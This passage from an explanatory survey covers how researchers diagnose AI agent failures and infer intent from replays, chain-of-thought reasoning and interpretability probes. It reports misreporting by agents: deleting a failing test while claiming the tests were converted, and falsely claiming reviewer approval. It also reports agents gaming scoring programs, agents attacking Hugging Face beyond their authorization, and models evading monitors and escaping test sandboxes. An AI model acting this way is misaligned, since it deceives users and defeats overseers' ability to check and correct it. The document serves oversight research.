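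The outside world can also change between runs. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Their software avoids this for the steps before the edit by checking that each call matches the recorded one and then returning the recorded response. This reproduced the original failure in 80.8 percent of attempts, compared with 68.0 percent for full re-runs. After the edit, the agent may make a new call that has no recorded response.

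If that new action is a payment or an email, it can't safely go to a real bank or customer. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope, and Canale and Soulis use a simulated shop that they can reset. A company can build similar substitutes for its own tools, but the results depend on how closely the substitutes resemble the real systems.

Replay may also show that a failure has no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 percent of failures on *tau-bench*, and that the share ranged from 0 to 87.4 percent across benchmarks. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure partway through a run with the chance from the beginning. Of 25 natural failures, 13 could be traced to something that developed during the run and 7 gave unstable results. In the other 5, the agent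 was likely to fail from the start, so searching for a bad step would waste time.

### When a transcript-based estimate is enough

Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept an estimate of a failure's cause from the transcript, instead of a replay, if the developer of the method has validated it on a representative set of cases whose causes were tested by replay, and reports its accuracy and uncertainty. A company with 5,000 failed runs could replay a random sample of a few hundred in a sandbox, measure how often a judge's diagnoses match the results, and use the judge for the rest. The company would have to repeat the validation after changing the agent, since a new model may fail for different reasons.

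Some methods already learn from replays. *DAAF* (2026) uses corrections that researchers carried out to train a program that predicts a correction's effect. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a suspected step and re-runs the later ones, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it predicts the later steps where it can't execute them. Researchers would need to validate those predictions before treating them like executed results.

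Agreement among models is a poor substitute for such validation. Canale and Soulis ranked 13 models by how often they chose the same step as the others, and again by how well their corrections worked. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) gives a range of consecutive steps that should contain the decisive error with a stated probability. The range helps decide how far to rewind a run, but if the calibration labels are experts' opinions, the guarantee applies to those opinions and not to the results of a replay.

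Whether a replay is needed also depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. *VERSE* (2026), which uses replays to improve coding agents' harnesses, found that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than the step responsible. A transcript may therefore be enough for a developer who wants to know whether agents often skip tests, or which runs to examine first. But even a well-validated judge can be wrong about a particular run, so a developer should replay that run if possible before blaming one step or claiming that the agent was pursuing a hidden goal.

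## Inferring intent from reasoning and reports

Replay requires many runs and a system that the experimenter can restore, so most judgments about what an agent was trying to do rest on the record alone. The record may contain the agent's actions, its written reasoning and its final report to the user, which are not always consistent with one another.

### A deleted test

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a coding agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent deleted a test that was failing. There are at least three possible explanations for the deletion.

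| Explanation | Reasoning the agent might write | Likely answer if the user asked about missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: it wrongly thought the test no longer applied | The test covers a feature that is gone | It explains why it removed the test |
| Shortcut: it couldn't convert the test and wanted to finish | The test keeps failing, but the rest works | It admits that it gave up on the test |
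| Concealment: it wanted the user to believe that no test was missing | The user shouldn't find out | It denies the deletion or avoids the question |

Other actions in the history can narrow the possible explanations for what an agent did. An agent that tried five times to repair a test before deleting it probably didn't think the test was obsolete. But repair attempts can't show what the agent wanted the user to believe.

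In this case the transcript included the agent's reasoning. Just before finishing, the agent wrote that there was "one test that I removed", that the test had been failing, and that "most of the core functionality remains intact". So it knew what it had deleted, and it gave no argument that the test was obsolete. In its report to the user, it then wrote that it had converted 16 tests in the file from which it had deleted one, under the heading "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark. A user who read that entry would have had no reason to look for a missing test.

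A shortcut is the best-supported explanation. It is harder to say whether the agent also meant to hide the shortcut. The agent doesn't mention keeping anything from the user in its reasoning, and it may write cheerful lists of accomplishments out of habit. The report was misleading either way. To learn more, an investigator could restore the run to the moment before the report, add a question from the user about missing tests, and see whether the agent admits the deletion.

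### Overselling and monitor evasion in 8,600 sessions

Zhang worked with the team at Transluce that makes Docent, and they wanted to know how often such things happen in ordinary use. Many tests of misbehavior use simulated scenarios, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently. The researchers therefore evaluated 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. Some came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. They looked for two behaviors:

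- Overselling success: the agent makes overconfident, misleading or false statements about its work, for instance by declaring an unfinished task done or concealing an ongoing error.
- Monitor evasion: the agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission.

A language model judge read each transcript and used a written rubric to decide whether the behavior was present, whether that decision was close, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or consequential. "Flagrant" meant blatant and persistent misbehavior, or evidence of malicious intent in the transcript. "Consequential" included destructive actions that are hard to reverse and unreviewed code sent straight to production.

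| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The SWE-chat percentages correspond to about 95 and 86 sessions. In some severe cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. In others, they reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them.

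These rates don't measure bad intent. An agent can oversell its work through carelessness, and a session can count as severe because of its consequences alone. When an agent rejects an action in its reasoning just before taking it, that is much stronger evidence of bad intent, because it shows the agent knew better.

To limit errors by the judge, the researchers first read individual sessions. Claude Fable then drafted the rubrics from a description of each behavior and a set of annotated transcripts, and the researchers reviewed the drafts and rewrote them where necessary. Each rubric included worked examples from separate runs that they had spot-checked. They took particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases, so the rates are better evidence that the behaviors occur than of how many cases the judge missed.

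If the judge wrongly marked 1 percent of harmless sessions as severe, about half of the severe cases in SWE-chat would be false alarms. An error rate that high is unlikely, since the judge marked almost none of Transluce's own sessions as severe. The large difference between the two collections is harder to explain. The models, the tasks and the users' supervision could all contribute, and Zhang warns that even comparisons between models are unreliable, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

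### Why written reasoning might reveal intent

ReAct's developers claimed that an agent's thoughts show the basis for its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gave a reason why this might be true for difficult tasks and described when it would stop being true. The paper was written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations.

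Most language models compute each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only as a token that the model has written. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can handle in one pass, the model has to write out some of the intermediate results, using the text as working memory. An agent that needs a long calculation to plan something harmful can therefore be expected to write down part of the plan, which a monitor can read before the agent acts.

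Whether this works depends on three conditions:

- The agent needs the written reasoning. If it can do the whole calculation within its layers, the text may leave out the important part.
- The text is legible, so that its words mean what a reader would take them to mean.
- Nothing has shaped the text for its reader. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write good-looking reasoning and go on behaving as before.

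Models also habitually write down a lot that they don't need to, which Korbak and colleagues count as a second reason to read models' reasoning. The agent that deleted the test, for example, could have done so without writing anything about it, because removing a few lines of code takes no long calculation. Evidence from this habit is less secure than evidence from reasoning the agent needs to write down, because further training could change the habit without making the agent worse at its work. Korbak and colleagues present the whole method as imperfect, partly because some harmful actions require very little reasoning.

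### What monitors gain from the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found in experiments that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

In early work on evaluating monitorability, METR (2026) had agents attempt a side task without a monitor noticing. When the agent was GPT-5, giving monitors access to its reasoning raised the share of attempts they caught by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR offers two possible explanations. It had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, while GPT-5's was unsummarized, and monitors already caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning. If the summaries were the problem, users of products that release only summaries also lose much of the benefit of monitoring an agent's reasoning.

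When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of success seemed to depend on how capable it was compared with the monitor. METR measured capability by how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete. A company that monitors its newest agent with an older, cheaper model is therefore at a disadvantage if it can see only the agent's actions.

The reasoning also helps to tell different kinds of problem apart. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. A log of actions can be enough to show that an action was unauthorized, but distinguishing a mistake from an unsanctioned strategy usually takes evidence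 of what the agent knew and expected.

### How well models can control what they write

A model that could control its reasoning at will could leave out anything that would reveal its intent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested how well models could control their reasoning. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing benchmarks in science, general knowledge, tool use and coding, and adding an instruction about the reasoning. For example, some instructions told the model to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words connected with the problem.

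The 13 models followed these instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of their reasoning traces, though they usually understood what to do. Many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway.

The test uses obedience as a stand-in for the ability to hide things, which is hard to measure directly. A model that follows a user's instruction about lowercase letters is not hiding anything, and a model with its own goal might try harder or control other features of its text. OpenAI therefore described the test as an early warning, and said it didn't know why models controlled their text so poorly or whether that would change.

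A second OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026), examined how the ways developers build and train models affect this control. It also measured how well models reason without writing anything down. The table combines the two studies.

| Change | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Somewhat more control over the reasoning text, tapering off at larger sizes | March |
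| Longer reasoning | Less control | March |
| Telling the model that someone is monitoring it | Slightly more control | March |
| Reinforcement learning | Less control in an open math model | March |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control | November |
| Training on text that models generated | Can increase control | November |
| Better prediction of ordinary text before later training | Better reasoning without written working | November |
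| Some changes to the model's architecture | Better reasoning without written working | November |

The March study found that a 7-billion-parameter model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on math, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can also raise control. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards and on the starting model, so developers can't rely on reinforcement learning to keep reasoning honest.

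Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. The causes they identify make this trend hard to avoid, because better text prediction is one of the main reasons developers train larger models.

Training can also shape the reasoning by accident. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but its systems did so in some training runs. The company investigated and found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.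 So a limited amount of accidental grading may do little harm, but OpenAI expects that enough grading pressure would make the reasoning less informative.

### Hard problems without written working

The condition that has weakened fastest is the agent's need for its written reasoning. On December 2, 2026, AISI published measurements from its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The report concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

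*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that AISI had models answer math problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how long a human would need, not how long the models took.

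*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the same ability on a different and broader set of tasks. It estimated how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs, for Astra to have a 50% chance of completing it without written reasoning. The most likely range was 15 to 40 minutes, but anything from 8 minutes to an hour was plausible because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few that were hard enough to show its limit. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra came out in September 2026.

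Astra improved most clearly on tasks in which one step builds on another. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model should have to write down calculations of this kind. Their argument still holds in principle, since some calculations are too long for any fixed number of layers, but Astra can do much more than earlier models before it has to write anything down. Someone reading its transcript can no longer assume that a plan that would take a human half an hour to work out would leave any trace in the text.

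For many questions about intent, the limit on how much a model can reason without writing it down never mattered, because the choices involved are simple. In the revenue example, copying a figure from a draft slide takes no more reasoning than checking the company's books, and even a weak model could do it without writing down why. When models have written out their reasoning for such choices, they have done so out of habit rather than because they needed to.

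OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' did. According to The Stack, an independent review by AISI confirmed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than older ones.

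However, the models still had difficulty keeping the content out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This is encouraging for anyone who reads long histories, and it agrees with OpenAI's finding in March that control declines as reasoning gets longer. AISI's result covers only models explicitly told to omit something, and the institute has no figures on how often models leave things out in normal use.

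If reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to depend more on actions, and AISI's results suggest this won't be enough. In a simulation, models tried to leave an isolated test environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made an attempt in the weakest environment, it escaped undetected 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. Phoenix reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

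TNW (2026) reported that Astra's release also divided people who had written the 2025 paper together. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Two months later, he co-authored the November study. The dispute therefore seems to be more about how alarmed people should be and what developers should do than about whether monitoring is getting harder.

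### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted

Investigators had to infer intent on a much larger scale after July 2026, when about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to find out why the agents attacked.

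OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents shared with one another. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify the records, then checked selected passages by hand.

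To study motives, the analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis agents tagged every motive they found in the reasoning, so one agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
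| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to exploit reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60 percent, it was learning how the scoring worked, and for about 30 percent, it was finding solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

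Some agents that broke into a company's servers during a test had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI used no such check. The evidence for this belief was in the agents' reasoning and messages. An observer who saw only their actions might well have assumed that they were looking for the answers.

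Some agents also acted against their own interest. One agent with much of its budget left considered ending its run early so that others could learn from the result, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An early, unsuccessful finish would look like a mistake to someone who saw only the actions. The hypothesis that every agent wanted only to maximize its own score would predict this decision poorly.

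The agents' reasoning also made an innocent misunderstanding unlikely. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognized that their behavior was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. A few agents held back for ethical reasons, and one declined to join, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

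Reasoning can also show whom an agent meant to deceive. Many agents wanted to mislead the scoring program, and the investigators found that reasoning about changing the record was always directed at the program, not people. They found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid human detection, but cautioned that their searches could have missed stronger cases.

One important strength of the chains of thought as evidence was that the agents seemed to have no interest in altering them, even though a scoring program with the full transcript could have read them. The investigators weren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about who reads their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the condition that nothing shapes the reasoning to suit its reader still largely held for these agents.

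Much of the text, however, was terse and full of private references, and the investigators found it hard to interpret without a lot of context. In some places they published a paraphrase and marked the parts they were unsure of.

The investigators also acknowledged that their confidence was limited. They had not had time to check the motive tags in detail. The analysis agents had made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that the description was deceptive, and a second analysis agent, asked to review the write-up, suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

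Another reason to doubt the analysis was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the analysis agents, was also behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The records also had gaps, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified in small tests. For all these reasons, the investigators were less sure of their account than they would be after a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. They had to use AI agents because they had only six days to go through over a thousand very long transcripts.

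The investigators could not check the motives by changing the agents' circumstances either. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that such an investigation should examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different conditions. That question was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI. The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

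## Looking inside the model across many steps

If a model can work out a plan without writing it down, the remaining evidence of the plan is in the model's internal computation. Anyone who runs an open model can record that computation, but the record consists of numbers that researchers have to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how this computation produces a model's behavior. Researchers have only recently tried its methods on agents.

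### The main methods

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer updates these numbers by adding its results to them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as refining the information step by step. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the information at each token. The numbers these parts produce for a given text are called activations.

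| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Activations from a middle layer | The words the model would favor if it stopped at that layer |
| Linear probe | Activations, with labeled examples for training | A score for one property, such as whether the next action will be invalid |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A few active "features" out of many thousands, which people can try to name |
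| Activation patching | Activations from a normal run, and a second run with part of the input corrupted | The change in the output when one normal activation is put back |
| Steering | A direction to add to the activations as the model writes | A changed output |

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from the labeled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information related to the label. The model may not use that information, so researchers turn to patching and steering, which change the activations and measure the effect.

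A single number in the network is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this problem by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

### Three assumptions that agents break

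Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that the successes of these methods depended on three assumptions:

- Localizability: a few parts of the model and a few places in the input are responsible for the behavior. If a model has to name the city of the Eiffel Tower, replacing the landmark with the Colosseum changes the answer from Paris to Rome. An agent's next click may depend on the task, the page, the available actions and several earlier steps.
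- Stationarity: the inputs stay comparable. Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect, but an agent that takes a different action soon has a different page and a different history in front of it. The failure may also appear many steps after the decision that caused it, so a researcher may examine the wrong call.
- A closed system: everything that determines the outcome is inside the model. If a website changes between two visits, the same computation can succeed on one and fail on the other.

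The closed-system problem affects explanations of an agent's results more than explanations of its choices, because each choice still comes from the model and the text it received. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, a second paper by the same four researchers on the same experiments, leaves out the closed-system assumption. Stationarity is also less of a problem when studying one saved step than when comparing steps.

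The position paper also distinguishes two levels of failure. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something incorrectly, for example by leaving a closing bracket out of a command. In a trajectory-level failure, each action may be well formed, but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing. For example, an agent that had to find a footballer's World Cup statistics on espn.com searched the web instead and ended up on Wikipedia. Aghzal and colleagues think current methods can partly explain surface-level failures but fall short on trajectory-level ones.

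They acknowledge that some failures lie between the two levels. The wrong year in the revenue example could belong to either, depending on why the model wrote it.

### An agent that clicks on things that aren't there

To test the argument, Aghzal and colleagues studied web agents that try to use buttons and search boxes missing from the page. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, and worked on live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of available actions and an instruction to choose one. The researchers counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. In 300 episodes of at most 10 interactions each, the agent took 2,071 actions, of which 32.6 percent were hallucinated.

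In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search box labeled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead.

In such cases, the logit lens showed that when the agent had to name a page element, the model's later layers converged on general words such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". At layer 24, the model often favored the Chinese word for "search" before switching to English. When the action was valid, the same layers converged on words from the actual page. In the invalid cases, the agent seems to have written down a general idea of what to do next without matching it to the page.

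The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the error. They amplified each feed-forward network tenfold, one at a time, and added noise to individual attention heads. No single change reproduced the original error. Some changes made valid actions invalid, but the results were often gibberish such as "VAR-1000000000" rather than the plausible search boxes the agent normally made up.

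Changing several parts together helped only a little. The best combination tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 percent of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4 percent of the valid ones. Because valid actions are twice as common as hallucinated ones, this would fix about 29 and break about 16 of every 1,000 actions. This combination was the best of more than 40, so some of the gain may be luck.

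Patching partly showed which parts of the input the agent's choice depended on. The researchers took cases in which the agent had written "Search" and corrupted different parts of the prompt. The average probability of "Search" was 0.67 when they corrupted the task description but only 0.33 when they corrupted the list of actions, so the list clearly mattered. Restoring the normal activations at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.36. Layer 27 is the model's last (counting from zero), so restoring it comes close to restoring the output itself, which makes this result less informative.

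The experiment doesn't show why the list led the agent to look for a search box. The relevant part of the input also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, and corrupting the list didn't change its choice because it could copy the element from its history.

The researchers also tried to create matched pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and running the agent again. The agent hallucinated in only 38 percent of these re-runs. One step later, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28 percent of the time, and the two runs had often reached quite different pages.

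### A better fix without a full explanation

Probes were much more successful. A probe on layer 18 predicted with an AUROC of 0.80 whether the next action would be hallucinated, before the model had started writing its response. The model writes a one-sentence thought before each action, so the signal was present before the thought as well.

The researchers then used a probe's weights as a steering direction. The best setting fixed 85 percent of hallucinated actions and broke 7 percent of valid ones, a far better result than changing individual parts of the model. At twice the strength, however, steering fixed no hallucinated actions and broke 97 percent of valid ones.

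When the researchers presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, the same steering direction fixed only 58 percent of the hallucinated actions. The percentages imply that the tests used only about 41 such actions in the original format and 31 in the new one, but a drop this large is still unlikely to be chance. The direction therefore seems to depend partly on how the prompt is written. A developer who changed an agent's harness would have to test the probe again.

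An action also counts as "fixed" as long as it appears on the list, even if it is a click on a real but useless link. The experiment didn't measure whether steering helped the agent complete its task.

A sparse autoencoder was the least useful method. Aghzal and colleagues used one with 131,072 features that others had trained on this model. Most of the ten features with the largest differences between hallucinated and valid actions promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suggest that autoencoders trained on ordinary text may lack features for things agents do, such as keeping track of a goal.

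*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* concludes that these tools can detect the agent's decision and steer it, but can't explain how the model makes it. The case supports that conclusion for this model and this error, but is weaker evidence about agents in general, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They tested one small model on one kind of task, and didn't run the same methods on a comparable task without an agent. Changing individual parts of the model may therefore have worked poorly because the changes were crude, not because of anything special about agents.

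It is even weaker evidence about long histories. The prompt contained at most the last three steps, and most of the analyses examined one decision at a time. A simple program could also catch every hallucinated action by comparing it with the list. Aghzal and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that behavioral tests can miss rare failures and can't explain them. That is fair, but in their example the outside check works perfectly.

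### Signals before a tool call

Tatsat and Shater trained probes to detect missing tool calls that a log can't show. Before each action, the probes estimate whether the task requires a tool and how risky the next tool call would be. The researchers used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and recorded agent runs from NVIDIA.

For each step, the researchers gave the model the history up to that point and averaged its activations over the last 32 tokens. A sparse autoencoder turned these averages into features, which the probes used to make predictions. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes directly on the activations. The table shows the probes' accuracy on runs not used in training.

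| Prediction | GPT-OSS, features | GPT-OSS, raw activations | Gemma, features | Gemma, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool is needed | 75.3 | 81.8 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| Low, medium or high risk | 90.3 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 96.3 |

The features gave less accurate predictions than raw activations, but Tatsat and Shater accept this because a reviewer can look up which features triggered an alarm. The risk scores also look better than they are, because most tool calls are low-risk. A program that always answered "low" would be right 88.8 percent of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7 percent for Gemma. It would miss every high-risk call, though, while the feature-based probes found about 70 percent of them.

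In a further test, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2 percent of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. The probe was trained on whether the task required a tool, not on whether the model called one, and it flagged about the same share of all steps that required a tool. Its score may therefore reflect the kind of request in the prompt more than a decision by the model, so the flagged omissions don't establish that the model recognized the need for a tool and then ignored it.

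The names of the strongest features fit this more modest reading. For GPT-OSS, they included "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", which describe the text the model is processing. For risk in Gemma, the names were mostly about passwords and logging in.

Tatsat and Shater also set the ten most important features to zero, which reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases. This changed only the probe's input, and the model ran as before. The researchers say they would have to intervene while the model is writing to find out whether the features control its tool calls.

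### Estimating the chance of success at each step

A run can begin well and go wrong later. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It correctly went to the toilet and searched the shelves, but then tried to open a drawer that didn't exist. The researchers wanted to know whether they could tell from the model's activations when a run starts to fail. For their agents, they trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on expert runs in two text-based environments.

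They first estimated how promising each step was by letting the agent continue from it N times:

rₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ r(τₜ, eᵢ)

Here τₜ is the run up to step t, eᵢ is one continuation, and r is the final reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 8 of 10 continuations succeed, then rₜ is 0.8.

The researchers then used conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting the rate of mistakes, to decide which steps to label as successful or failing. It compares a step's score with those of known successful and failing steps. Suppose there are 99 steps of each kind. If 60 of the successful ones scored 0.8 or lower, and 4 of the failing ones scored 0.8 or higher, the two p-values are

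p(success) = (60 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.61

p(failure) = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05

With a threshold of 0.1, the step is consistent with success and inconsistent with failure, so it gets a success label. This threshold limits each kind of labeling error to 10 percent, provided the new steps come from the same distribution as the known ones. That condition may not hold if the agent or its tasks change.

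Finally, the researchers trained separate probes for each layer and step to predict the labels. The table gives the range of accuracy across four layers, from step 2 to step 10.

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (school science experiments), familiar tasks | 83% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 50% | 100% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 60% | 95% |

The results are good on average, but individual figures are uncertain. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests only 20 test cases per step. With 20 cases, a score of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 19 points. The labeling rule also leaves out steps that fit both groups or neither, so the probes classified only the clearer cases.

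Kaur and colleagues also steered the ScienceWorld agent toward "success" at step 3, which improved its accuracy by 1.1 percent. Sampling several attempts and choosing the best improved it by 2.8 percent, and two kinds of further training improved it by 4.2 and 6.8 percent. Steering took much less compute, but its gain was small, so the evidence supports using the success direction as a warning signal more than using it to correct an agent.

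### A second model's activations

The probes described so far used activations from the model that chose the next action. Some failure-attribution methods, such as OAT, instead use activations from a second model that reads the finished transcript. This works even when only the developer can access the agent's activations, but it shows the second model's internal state rather than the agent's.

*ReCast* takes the same approach. It gives failed runs to Qwen3.5-27B and first checks whether the model's activations already distinguish the faulty step from the others. The table shows the results on the Who&When benchmark. A similarity of 1 to the previous step means that the two steps' activations point in the same direction. Separation ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that faulty steps and other steps are mixed together.

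| Representation of a step | Similarity, automatically assembled systems | Separation | Similarity, hand-crafted systems | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations in the last layer | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Text embedding (a standard numerical summary of the words) | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| ReCast, after training | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The raw activations hardly distinguished faulty steps from the others, and did slightly worse than a much smaller model's summary of the words. To get a better representation, the researchers selected the most informative layers, measured how each step differed from the average step in successful runs, and trained a small network to move faulty steps away from the others.

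This network found the exact step in 45.4 percent of failures from automatically assembled systems and 33.3 percent from hand-crafted ones. The best competing method in the same tests scored 39.8 and 24.1 percent. However, SOAP had scored 47.6 and 34.5 percent on somewhat different test sets, so the results don't establish that *ReCast* is the best method available. For 1,112 of the 1,496 failed runs *ReCast* trained on, the label came from at least two language models that had read the transcript and agreed.

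A model's activations can contain information that its answer leaves out. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small models' answers about failed runs with what linear probes could extract from the same models. When asked directly, Qwen 7B found the faulty step in 11 to 14 percent of the shorter runs, depending on the prompt. A probe on its activations found it in 47.6 percent, close to the 52.4 percent that the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra achieved by answering.

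The comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled failures and the models answering the question were not. Part of the gap may therefore come from the probes learning how the benchmark's annotators assign blame. But Zheng and colleagues also found attention heads that tended to focus on the faulty step, and strengthened those heads' influence on the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's own score to 30.2 percent, which suggests that the model already contained at least some information about which step was faulty but failed to use it.

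### Feature attribution and whole runs

Feature attribution, an older way to explain a model, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to small variations of one input. SHAP uses the Shapley value, the same rule that Shah used to divide responsibility between steps. Chaduvula and colleagues compared these methods with diagnosis from an agent's trace.

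They first used a classifier that decides from the text of a job advertisement whether the job is in information technology. When they changed the input slightly, the ranking of the most important words stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.61 when they replaced the simpler classifier with a neural network.

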